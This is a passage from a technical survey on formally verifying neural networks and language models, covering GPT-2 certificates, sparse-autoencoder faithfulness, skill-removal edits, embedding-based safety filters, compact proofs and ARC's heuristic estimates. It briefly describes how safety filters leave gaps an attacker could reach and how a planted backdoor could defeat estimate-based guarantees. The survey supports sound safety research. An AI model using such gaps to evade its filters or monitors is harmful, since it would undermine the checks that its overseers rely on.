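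GenBaB's developers also proposed the vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues reproduce their description of its two models, which have three attention heads per layer. The two-layer model divides each picture into four patches, and the three-layer model divides it into sixteen. The patches serve as tokens, so both models have shorter inputs than most sentences. The developers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because its mean and scale are then fixed. The models classify 60 and 62 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties in 2026.

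### A pretrained model with 124 million parameters

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the complete GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The property to be verified is that the model's most likely next token stays the same when each number in every token's embedding changes by up to 0.002.

The method approximates the whole stack of layers below a given point by a single linear function around the original prompt, because going layer by layer would produce far too many noise terms. With eight tokens of 768 numbers each, the input can move in 6,144 directions, and the method keeps the 128 that matter most. A remainder term covers the other directions and the curvature that the linear function misses. For the product of queries and keys, the method keeps quadratic terms, so it can use the fact that x² can't be negative.

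The verifier certified 45 of 50 prompts when it compared the top token only with the rest of the 20 most likely tokens. Those 45 were all the prompts on which attacks had failed. When it compared the top token with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it certified 20 prompts. Each prompt took about 18 seconds.

The weak point is the size of the remainder, which the team estimates by sampling inputs and doubling the result as a safety factor. They describe their certificates as sound, but the error on other inputs could be more than twice the largest sampled error. The method also includes a formula that gives a guaranteed bound, but on a four-layer test model that bound was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. With a remainder that large, few of the GPT-2 certificates would be likely to hold. Attacks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no false certificate in 450 checks,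 which is good evidence that the certified answers are stable but isn't a proof by the standard that applies to α,β-CROWN or Marabou.

### Long contexts in recurrent models

All these verifiers do more work as the prompt gets longer. In recurrent models such as Mamba, the internal state has a fixed size, which can make the length irrelevant. Suppose one number in the state follows the rule

new h = 0.9·h + u,

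where u depends on the current token and lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Starting from zero, h can never exceed 1.1/(1 − 0.9) = 11, however long the text. Intervals find this limit exactly, and a verifier can compute it without going through the text token by token.

The result requires the multiplier to be a non-negative number. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* gives an example where each step rotates a pair of numbers and shrinks it by 15 percent. Interval bounds must enclose the rotated box in a larger upright box, so they grow by 20 percent per step while the true values stabilize.

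The experiments used film reviews of up to 512 words and models with two layers of width 64. The verifier had to prove that a review's classification would stay the same for any combination of synonym substitutions in the review and in a passage placed before it, and for any number of copies of that passage. It could not certify any reviews for models trained in the ordinary way. After certified training, a simple gated model classified 83.7 percent of reviews correctly and was certified on 72.2 percent.

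The model achieved this partly because its training capped how long its state could retain information. After 4,096 neutral words, the state held no detectable trace of the review. A model that soon loses earlier text is easy to certify against changes to that text, but a language model that has to use a long document needs to retain it.

### Balls, synonyms and all prompts

Even a small ball around an image contains a vast number of other pictures that a camera could in principle produce, but a ball around a text prompt can contain no other text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured the distance from their prompts to the nearest prompt with one token swapped, and their ε values were 3 to 7 percent of that distance. The set around each GPT-2 prompt therefore contains infinitely many lists of vectors, but only the original prompt can be typed. The others matter only if someone can feed vectors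 into the model directly.

For the ball to reach another token, ε would have to be at least 14 times as large. The error in bounding a product grows with the ranges of both factors, so it would rise about 200-fold in the first attention layer, and softmax and the later layers would add to it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues needed a set up to 3,500 times as wide as their ball to enclose five paraphrases of one sentence, and they used it only to study attention in the first layer of a small model.

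When only one word changes, a simpler way to get a guarantee is to try every word in the vocabulary in that position. Shi and colleagues had already done this, which checked every real one-word replacement there with no relaxation error. Their certified distance covers fewer words than that check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball in embedding space may contain few meaningful words, and that this limits the practical value of such proofs for language.

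Proofs about synonym substitution cover inputs that people could type. In the recurrent-model experiments, each word had up to eight permitted substitutes, and a box enclosed the embeddings of the word and all its substitutes. For a review of 512 words, the product of these boxes covers up to 9^512 texts (more than 10^488), too many to test one by one. Liu and colleagues cite *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), which uses boxes around meaningful words in a similar way.

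The box also contains points that match no word, and the proof must hold for those too, so it can fail even when every real substitution is harmless. Someone also has to decide which words count as synonyms, and the guarantee still applies only to rewordings of texts the verifier was run on.

A person trying to get harmful output from a language model can type anything, so a safety guarantee has to cover every prompt up to some length. No bound-propagation result does this for a transformer language model. A verifier could put a box around the embeddings of the whole vocabulary at every position, but with ranges that wide the relaxations would allow almost any output. It would also have to check a condition that every acceptable answer meets, because requiring the answer to stay the same makes sense near one prompt, but no useful model gives the same answer to every prompt.

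*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* tries to certify that a model's classification of a review stays the same after any preceding text, of any length, made from a chosen set of tokens. When the set contained a single neutral token, so that the text could only repeat it, the method certified 86 percent of reviews for Mamba and 76 percent for the gated model. It certified none with sets of 8 or 64 tokens.

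## Certifying parts of pretrained language models

A verifier that can't handle a whole transformer may still handle one part of it, such as a layer, an attention head, or a small classifier that reads the model's embeddings. Some of these parts are ordinary ReLU networks, and researchers have verified parts of models with more than a billion parameters. But such a proof covers only the inputs that the researchers assumed the part would receive. Someone still has to connect those inputs to the prompts people type, and the part's outputs to the text the model generates.

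### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to stand in for part of the model. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector h that passes from one block to the next and tries to reproduce it:

SAE(h) = D·φ(E·h + b) + c ≈ h.

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constants, and φ is an activation function. The hidden layer is much wider than h, with 24,576 "features" for the 768 numbers in GPT-2's vectors, but training keeps most features at zero for any one input. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to match what the model's feed-forward layer computes from h. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

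An auditor who reads these labels learns about the language model only if the stand-in computes nearly the same thing. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this into a property a verifier can check. For every h in a box, each coordinate of the stand-in's output must be within δ of the corresponding coordinate of the vector it is supposed to match. The verifier searches for the smallest δ it can prove, and an attack searches for the largest actual difference.

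A one-number example shows how the verifier benefits from treating the two networks as one. Suppose h lies between −1 and 1, and the autoencoder computes ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h), which equals h exactly. Zonotopes approximate this as h + ε1/4 − ε2/4, where ε1 and ε2 each lie between −1 and 1, so the result lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Subtracting that range from the range of h gives δ = 2.5, but if the verifier subtracts the formulas first, h cancels and δ falls to 0.5. The true difference is 0, so the remaining 0.5 comes entirely from approximating the two unstable ReLUs, and a real autoencoder can have thousands of them.

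The wide hidden layer needs less computation than its size suggests. It is the only non-linear layer in the stand-in, so when the input set is a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact limits of every feature's input. The verifier can then combine E, D and the slopes of the relaxed ReLUs into one 768 × 768 matrix, which reduces the computation in this step by a factor of about 32 for GPT-2. Finding the smallest provable δ for one sentence at one layer took up to 12 verifier queries and typically 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

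### How closely the stand-ins match

Ladner and Althoff tested stand-ins for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced words with synonyms or had a language model rephrase each sentence, and recorded the resulting vectors at one target word. They used the smallest box containing those vectors as the input set.

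The proven bounds on the difference δ were modest in GPT-2's first few layers, and below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1. They grew in later layers, but so did the differences that attacks found, so loose bounds can't fully explain the growth. For Llama's autoencoder at layer 1, with one synonym replaced, the median δ lay between 0.055 (found by attack) and 0.225 (proved). This autoencoder keeps only the 32 largest of its 131,072 features, a rule that is harder to relax than a ReLU. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the verifier could determine in advance whether a feature would be kept for only a few dozen features.

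Training can tighten the bounds. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with an extra loss term that penalises the size of the set of possible differences, and the proven δ fell by about 90 percent. But the median δ was still about 50, for boxes that typically extended only 0.7 from their centre in their widest direction. A bound that allows a possible error of 50 in some coordinate is too loose to show that the stand-in is faithful.

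The benefit also depends on the size of the box. The next table gives the median proven δ when every coordinate of h can change by the same amount:

| Change allowed in each coordinate | Original autoencoder | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest box, training made the bound almost three times looser.

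An auditor would care more about whether the same features stay active. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could overtake it anywhere in the box. Only two or three of the original top 20 features passed this test, and retraining barely helped. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose predicted next token changed for 21 percent of the single-synonym replacements. The test is also pessimistic because it assumes that all the other features can reach their upper limits at once, which may not be possible for any single input.

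The attacks have a similar weakness, because they may not correspond to any real sentence. In one example, the input to Gemma 2 2B was "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", and four of the eight strongest features concerned biology. An attack removed all four from the top eight by using a point inside the box of vectors, but Ladner and Althoff don't show that any rewording of the sentence produces that point.

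A more serious limitation of the proofs is that each layer's box is built from vectors observed at that layer, because the bounds would become too loose if the verifier carried a set of prompts through the earlier layers. The proof therefore covers the observed paraphrases and the points between them, but a paraphrase that nobody ran could produce a vector outside the box. Even a perfectly faithful stand-in might also lack a feature for the dangerous topic an auditor is looking for.

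### Attention heads in GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues, whose whole-model results for GPT-2 appeared in the previous section, also certified individual attention heads. Their main query was whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings changes by up to ε. Softmax never changes the order of the attention scores, so the verifier can skip it and compare the scores directly.

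In the simplest case, a rival's score minus the leader's is a quadratic formula in the input changes. Suppose it is −0.5 + 0.3t − 0.4t², where t lies between −1 and 1. If a method lets t² range from −1 to 1, the last term can reach +0.4, so the upper bound is 0.2 and the proof fails. Since t² can't be negative, its range can be narrowed to 0 to 1, which lowers the bound to −0.2 and proves that the leader's score stays higher.

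The table shows the percentage of queries that each method certified. The attack column gives the percentage of queries for which an attack failed to change the leading token. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model and layer | ε | Withstood attack | Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Intervals | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.001 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.001 | 78.1 | 47.9 | 26.9 | 0.2 |
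| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.001 | 62.5 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 90.9 | 41.1 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.001 | 83.1 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

CROWN does worse than the interval method used here because it relaxes each of the 64 products that sum to an attention score separately and loses the cancellation between them, while the interval method bounds the sum as a whole. The CROWN baseline also lacked the slope optimisation that competition verifiers use, so 0.2 percent probably understates what current tools could do.

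The figures come from small samples: five prompts of eight tokens each for GPT-2's layers 0 and 1, one prompt for layer 2, and three for GPT-2 medium. Each prompt took about 2,700 seconds on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. At ε = 0.001, the method certified fewer than a sixth of the queries on that model that withstood attack.

The input changes are also tiny. The earlier figure, that ε values of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest token, is based on the closest pair of tokens in the vocabulary of BERT-tiny, a much smaller model. The same values are only 1 to 2 percent of the median distance between a token and its nearest neighbour.

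Certificates can still reveal differences that ordinary inspection misses. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's layer 0 that attend to an earlier occurrence of a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, one head's behaviour was certified on all 60 prompts and the other's on only one. However, stability isn't always desirable. In a two-head toy model, the more stable head mattered less because the task required attention to change with the input.

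### Are these certificates sound?

Like the whole-model certificates, the attention certificates for every layer after the first rely on an error estimated from sampled inputs, in this case 30 of them. They are therefore not proofs, but they would be if they used the method's guaranteed formula instead.

The whole-model tests on GPT-2 originally multiplied a sampled estimate by 1.5, but attacks found two prompts for which the certificate was false. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed both errors and lowered the share of prompts certified at ε = 0.002 from 54 to 40 percent. The larger multiplier corrects the failures that the attacks found, but it doesn't guarantee that there are no others.

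Some of the attention results have a further problem. A successful attack is a counterexample, so a sound verifier cannot certify more queries than withstood attack. One type of query tests whether the most-attended token keeps at least 20 percent of a head's attention. On GPT-2's layer 0, with ε = 0.005, the paper reports that 85.4 percent of 480 such queries were certified but only 44.8 percent withstood attack. Unless the two figures use different criteria, at least 195 certificates are false. The paper presents a similar excess at ε = 0.001 as an advantage of the method.

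This contradiction doesn't affect the main query at layer 0, where the certified share stays below the share that withstood attack and the bound needs no sampling. But on a four-layer toy transformer, the method certified 85 percent of the main queries at the last layer, although only 80 percent had withstood attack. The results for later layers are best read as evidence of stability, and calling them "certified" overstates them.

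### Proving that an edit removed a skill

Developers sometimes edit a model to remove an ability, for example by switching off the neurons responsible, and test whether the ability is gone. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) instead uses a verifier to try to prove two properties of the edited network. The output that signals the unwanted skill must stay at or below zero for every input in one set, and the output for a skill worth keeping must stay above zero for every input in another.

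They also prove that no finite set of tests chosen by a fixed procedure can establish removal if the tester sees only the model's outputs. The proof hides a narrow spike between the test points. With one input x between 0 and 1, take

ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6) − 0.05.

This output is positive only between 0.45 and 0.55, so the skill would appear to be gone in tests at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Moving the three switching points closer together can make the spike arbitrarily narrow, but a verifier that analyzes the weights still finds it.

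Uddin and colleagues built a two-input network on this principle that passed 40,401 tests. Ordinary training produced the same kind of failure in three of 160 networks with four or five inputs. In those three networks, the skill survived in less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. Random testing could show that such a region is probably small, but could not rule it out.

An exact solver could prove removal and preservation for a simplified transformer with vectors of eight numbers, two attention heads and prompts of six tokens. The solver allowed each token's embedding to be any weighted mixture of the embeddings in the vocabulary, so the proof covers every possible prompt of that length, plus a small amount of noise. A safety guarantee would need this kind of coverage, but the method doesn't scale. In tests with one head and a little noise, a query took 230 seconds with vectors of eight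 numbers and exceeded the 300-second limit with vectors of twelve.

For a standard two-layer transformer of width 64, the team switched to CROWN, which could handle only small changes to the embeddings. CROWN certified removal for changes of up to 0.0091, while an attack first succeeded at 0.03. The two preservation properties held up to 0.0079 and 0.0098. Replacing a single token moves the embedding about 324 times as far as the certified radius. The team trained this model from scratch, and it is much smaller than GPT-2.

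In the toy networks, switching off neurons that served only the unwanted skill did no provable damage to the other skill. But steering, which adds a fixed vector to the internal values, steadily reduced the range over which the other skill was guaranteed. In the simplified transformer, no amount of steering removed one skill while preserving the other.

A skill counted as removed can also still have some effect. In one network where the two skills shared neurons, the edit provably kept the unwanted output below zero, but the input behind that skill could still change the output by up to 10, compared with 63 before the edit. The skills in these experiments had exact definitions, such as detecting whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that harmful abilities in real models generally lack such definitions.

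### Classifiers on top of embeddings

A developer can also verify a small filter that screens the language model's inputs, instead of the model itself. The safeNLP benchmark comes from such work. A pretrained encoder converts a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs decides, for example, whether the sentence is a medical query or asks if the speaker is a robot. *ANTONIO* (2023) explains that verifying the encoder and classifier together would be preferable, but that the encoder was too large for the best verifiers, so the proofs start from the embedding.

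The classifier itself is easy to verify, and the two best tools in the 2026 competition settled every safeNLP query. It is much less clear what these verdicts mean for sentences.

Like the balls around GPT-2 prompts, a small box around one sentence's embedding is unlikely to contain another sentence. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022), the verifier succeeded within a distance of about 0.001, but the closest sentences in the data were about 0.05 apart. *ANTONIO* concludes that such proofs give no more assurance than measuring the classifier's accuracy. Casadio and colleagues used small cubes, extending 0.005 from each sentence, as one extreme in their experiments because they expected proofs to succeed on them.

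A larger box around a group of similar sentences could cover new wordings, but it also contains points that belong to the other class or to no sentence. *ANTONIO* reports that verification failed on boxes drawn simply around groups of data points. The 2022 study verified two boxes around sentences with small typing errors, but only for networks trained to be robust.

Suppose the classifier provably flags every embedding in some box. A developer who already has a sentence doesn't need the proof, because they can run the filter on it. The proof would be useful for sentences that nobody has tested, but the developer doesn't know which of those the encoder places in the box. An attacker needs only one harmful sentence that the encoder places outside it. A counterexample is equally hard to interpret, because there may be no sentence with that embedding.

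Larger filters have the same problem. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) analyses toxicity classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but verifies only the final step, which turns the model's internal vector into a probability. If that step is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, one calculation of the lowest sum in a box shows whether the filter flags every point in it. For the sum 2a − b, with a between 0.5 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.8, the lowest value is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. A positive sum means a probability above one half, so the filter would flag every point in this box.

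The time this takes grows linearly with the length of the vector and doesn't depend on how many layers come before it, so the method can be applied to a model with eight billion parameters. Every arrangement of boxes tested around harmful examples contained points that the filter would let through. This shows that the filters lack the guarantee, but not that someone could write a text that reaches one of those points.

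### Joining the guarantees together

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a general rule for combining proofs about components. One proof shows that the first component's output always meets some condition A. Another shows that the second component meets the required property P whenever its input meets A. Together they prove P for the whole system. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes this for autonomous systems that combine neural networks with conventional components, and identifies the choice of A as the main challenge.

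The two-ReLU network shows why. Let the first component compute z1 and z2 from the inputs, and let the second compute y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). If A is only the condition that z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, the tightest bound the second proof can give is y ≤ 4. If A is instead |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which is also true, the second proof gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum. Both chains are sound, but only the one using |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 proves the original property, y ≤ 2.5.

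For a filter, A would be the claim that the encoder maps every sentence of a certain kind into the box where the classifier is proven correct. The surrounding software is easier to verify, since a conventional proof could show that no message reaches the language model unless the filter passes it. The encoder is a transformer, so proving A involves all the difficulties of verifying a whole model. It also requires an exact description of the sentences A covers.

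Ladner and Althoff propose a similar chain through a complete language model. A verifier would compute a box containing every possible output of one block, then check that this box fits inside the input box assumed for the next. They have not yet completed one. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the input box they used was about five times too small.

Enlarging the box would weaken the proof about that layer. In the earlier table, increasing the allowed change from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median δ from 95 to 18,102, even after verification-aware training. A larger box would also produce a larger output set, so the boxes for later layers might have to grow too. Boxes also discard the relationships between coordinates at every join, as the weaker choice of A did in the two-ReLU example.

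Ladner and Althoff suggest either spending more computing time on tighter bounds or retraining the language model so that its blocks have smaller output sets. Retraining might work better, given how much training helped small image classifiers, but it could reduce the model's accuracy. The attention layers would also need proofs, because the existing proofs cover the vector at one position and attention combines vectors from different positions. If all of this succeeded, the guarantee would cover paraphrases of one sentence, and the verifier would have to build a new chain for the next sentence.

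## Proofs built from an explanation of the network

The verifiers described so far apply the same relaxations to every network, without using an explanation of how it reaches its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer solves its task, then used that explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. A proof is compact if it takes much less computation than running the model on every input.

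Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, proved once on paper, that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that calculation for one model. The second part is much longer, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

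In the Max-of-K task, the model reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The main experiments use K = 4, which gives 64^4 possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. The model is a transformer with one layer, a single attention head and no feed-forward network. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of it from different random starting points, and the copies had an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

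The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 49, 50 and 3, then 50 gets about 77 percent of the attention, 49 gets about 23 percent, and the other two get almost none. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so 50 gets the highest score. A direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

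The simplest proof doesn't use this explanation and runs the model on every sequence. A shorter one relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Roughly, a mixture of wrong numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. Each sequence can therefore be compared with simpler ones that have the same largest and last numbers and fill the other places with copies of those two and at most one other number from the original. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, and it assumes the numbers come in the order most likely to produce a wrong answer.

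Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by treating all numbers well below the largest as one group and bounding separate parts of the model independently. Bounding the parts independently can give a result far below the true minimum. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y runs from 0 to 63. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −63. Moving the shared y from one part to the other before computing the bounds removes this gap. In the next table, a trick of this kind doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

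| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped, parts bounded separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same without the trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Attention scores and direct path approximated cheaply | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Beyond that, even small reductions in length weaken the bound considerably. The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length that reduce the attention scores to a single pattern, and found that the bound tended to be tighter for models whose scores were closer to one pattern.

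The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. With 20 numbers there are about 10^36 sequences, and running the network on all of them would take 2^148 operations. The three-number proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average of 88.4 percent. Unlike the proofs about balls of embeddings, it covers every sequence that someone could type.

However, accuracy over random sequences is easy to measure without a proof. Testing 10,000 sequences would estimate the four-number model's accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which is much more precise than the 95 percent proof. The proof adds certainty and tests the explanation. That certainty would not be enough for a safety property, because an attacker could search for failures in the share of inputs for which the proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

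### Small errors that add up

No explanation matches a trained network exactly. The part an explanation leaves out looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect that noise could have.

Suppose 100 parts of a network each shift the score of the right answer up or down by 0.1, and the right answer leads by 3. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1. A proof that uses only the size of each shift has to allow for all 100 lowering the score, for a total of 10. That is more than the lead of 3, so the proof fails. With 10,000 parts, the typical total is around 10 and the worst case is 1,000.

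Errors can also multiply when the output of one matrix feeds into the next. The attention scores in the Max-of-K model come from a product of four matrices. In the model the team studied most closely, a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", accounts for nearly everything. Its strength (singular value) is about 7,440, compared with 15 for the next pattern. After removing the leading patterns from each matrix, the team tried to bound what remained. The table shows how far apart this remainder could push two scores for the same last number.

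| Method | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Best shortcut found | 5.67 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 |
| Shortcut applied to each matrix in turn | 97 |
| Overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by one changes its score by about 7. The real error is therefore too small to make the model rank 49 above 50, but an error of 97 could make it rank 37 above 50. The matrix-by-matrix shortcut for the attention scores lowered this model's guaranteed accuracy from 64 to 29 percent.

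Gross and colleagues could avoid this problem by multiplying out the matrices, which is feasible with 64 possible tokens and one layer. In a deep network with non-linear layers, no equivalent step covers all inputs at once. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up across layers.

### Modular addition and permutations

The Max-of-K model has no ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLUs, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had explained what the ReLU layer computes but checked that explanation by running every input.

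Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve. Each ReLU supplies one rectangle, and the total area gives the score for a candidate answer. The curve depends on the inputs, but its slope never exceeds 2. A rectangle of width w, centred on the point that sets its height, can therefore miss the true area by at most w²/2. Adding these limits gives one error bound that holds for all inputs, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of ReLUs.

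The proved bounds on the relative error ranged from 48 to 70 percent, while the actual error was between 3 and 5 percent. Some rectangles are too high and others too low, and the proof can't account for how these errors cancel. The bounds also cover only the output of the ReLU layer, so they don't establish how often the whole model is right.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain accuracy bounds for ReLU networks. Their main task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third. Their proof goes like this:

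1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it on one input. By symmetry, its margin for the right answer is the same on all the others.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones on each input.
4. Count the inputs on which that difference is smaller than the margin.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks and nothing for about half. In many of the failures, the network's weights departed from the explanation. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed 0 percent for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat that as a refutation of the explanation, because someone has to turn an informal explanation into a proof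 and may do it wastefully.

Compact proofs have so far been more useful for testing explanations than for certifying models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend them for testing explanations, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. They also cite a forthcoming paper on fine-tuning a network to match its interpretation, which resembles certified training. For language models, the explanation might come from sparse autoencoders, but their provable errors are already large at a single layer.

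### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, doesn't expect proofs to scale. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way in which parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Ruling these out means proving a lack of structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of π's decimal expansion, though almost everyone expects it.

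ARC proposes making a best estimate by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and calls the result a heuristic explanation. For π, the estimate is that a tenth of the digits are zeros. For the 100 small shifts, it would be a total of around 1 in either direction, well below the lead of 3. Anyone who later finds more structure can add it and update the estimate. ARC made this kind of estimate for the Max-of-K model by following the three-number proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The results were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

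An estimate isn't guaranteed to be right, so ARC needs another way to judge an explanation. Its method, surprise accounting, adds two quantities measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a named side:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the details that the explanation has to specify, so a long list of special cases scores badly. ARC's example asks why a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

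| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the OR makes 256 "true" outputs much less surprising. The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so the output has the form "A or not A", which is always true. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general.

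For neural networks, ARC hopes to train explanations with adjustable parameters to minimise total surprise. They would probably have to be trained alongside the network itself. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of the research programme, describes the programme's current goal as predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. This would guarantee the accuracy of the predictions, which is weaker than guaranteeing the network's behaviour on every input.

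### What an estimate gives up

The estimate holds only if the shifts are unrelated, whereas a proof that the 100 shifts total less than 3 would hold however they came about. Someone who planted a backdoor could have arranged for the shifts to line up on one unusual input, and an attacker could search for an input on which they happen to line up. These are the cases where a safety guarantee matters most. ARC proposes to search thoroughly for structure, and it wants to build explanations during training partly so that they would account for backdoors. But it has only preliminary ideas about how to define a thorough enough search.

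An estimate also can't replace a checkable certificate like those Marabou produces, because anyone relying on the estimate has to trust that nobody overlooked anything important.

An estimate is worked out from the network's weights, so it can use information that testing misses. This could help with outputs too rare to turn up in any sample, which would be its most important use for a language model.

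### Would AI systems that write proofs remove the obstacle?

AI systems can now write very long computer-checked proofs, which makes it much easier to find a proof when one exists. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for a one-layer model, and each follow-up required specialists to work out how a new kind of network functions. An AI system could do this work for many networks at once. It might also find better ways to bound errors. The best shortcut for bounding the attention scores gave a value three times the true one, and nobody has shown that 70 percent is the best guarantee a proof of that length can give.

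Some true properties of neural networks may have no short proof for a human or AI to find. For example, a ReLU network can imitate logic gates, so it can compute a function that scrambles 80-bit inputs into 100-bit outputs as thoroughly as a good cryptographic hash. With 2^80 inputs and 2^100 possible outputs, the chance that at least one input gives all zeros is about one in a million. The claim "this function never outputs all zeros" is therefore almost certainly true, but only by luck, and the only known way to prove it would be to try essentially every input. The coNP-hardness of proving network properties also suggests that some true properties have no short proof.

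Accepting longer proofs helps only a little. If proofs could be a thousand times longer, the brute-force Max-of-K proof could handle at most one more input number, and a search that doubles in size with every split could go only ten splits deeper.

The small trained networks in these experiments, unlike hash functions, clearly contain structure that a proof can use. It is not yet known how much of a large model's good behaviour depends on such structure and how much depends on errors that happen to cancel. AI provers could help to answer this, because repeated failure in an extensive search would be some evidence that no short proof exists. Ordinary software is a more promising target for them, because programmers usually have a reason for thinking their code works. For neural networks, AI systems might achieve more by redesigning or retraining the network so that a short proof exists than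 by searching for a proof about the existing network.

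## Bounding what a language model will say

A verifier can also work with a language model's outputs without analyzing its weights. The model writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A verifier with access to these probabilities can multiply those of the tokens in a response to get the response's exact probability. It can then list the most likely responses to a prompt, check each one, and separately add up the probabilities of those that pass and those that fail. These totals bound the probability of a bad response but don't prove that none can occur.

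### Searching the tree of responses

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, arrange all possible responses to one prompt as a tree, in which each branch is the beginning of a response. Their tool, BEAVER, starts with the empty response and repeats these steps:

1. Pick the open branch with the highest probability.
2. If the branch is unfinished, run the model once and replace the branch with all its one-token extensions.
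3. If the branch is a finished response, run an automatic check on it and record whether it passes.
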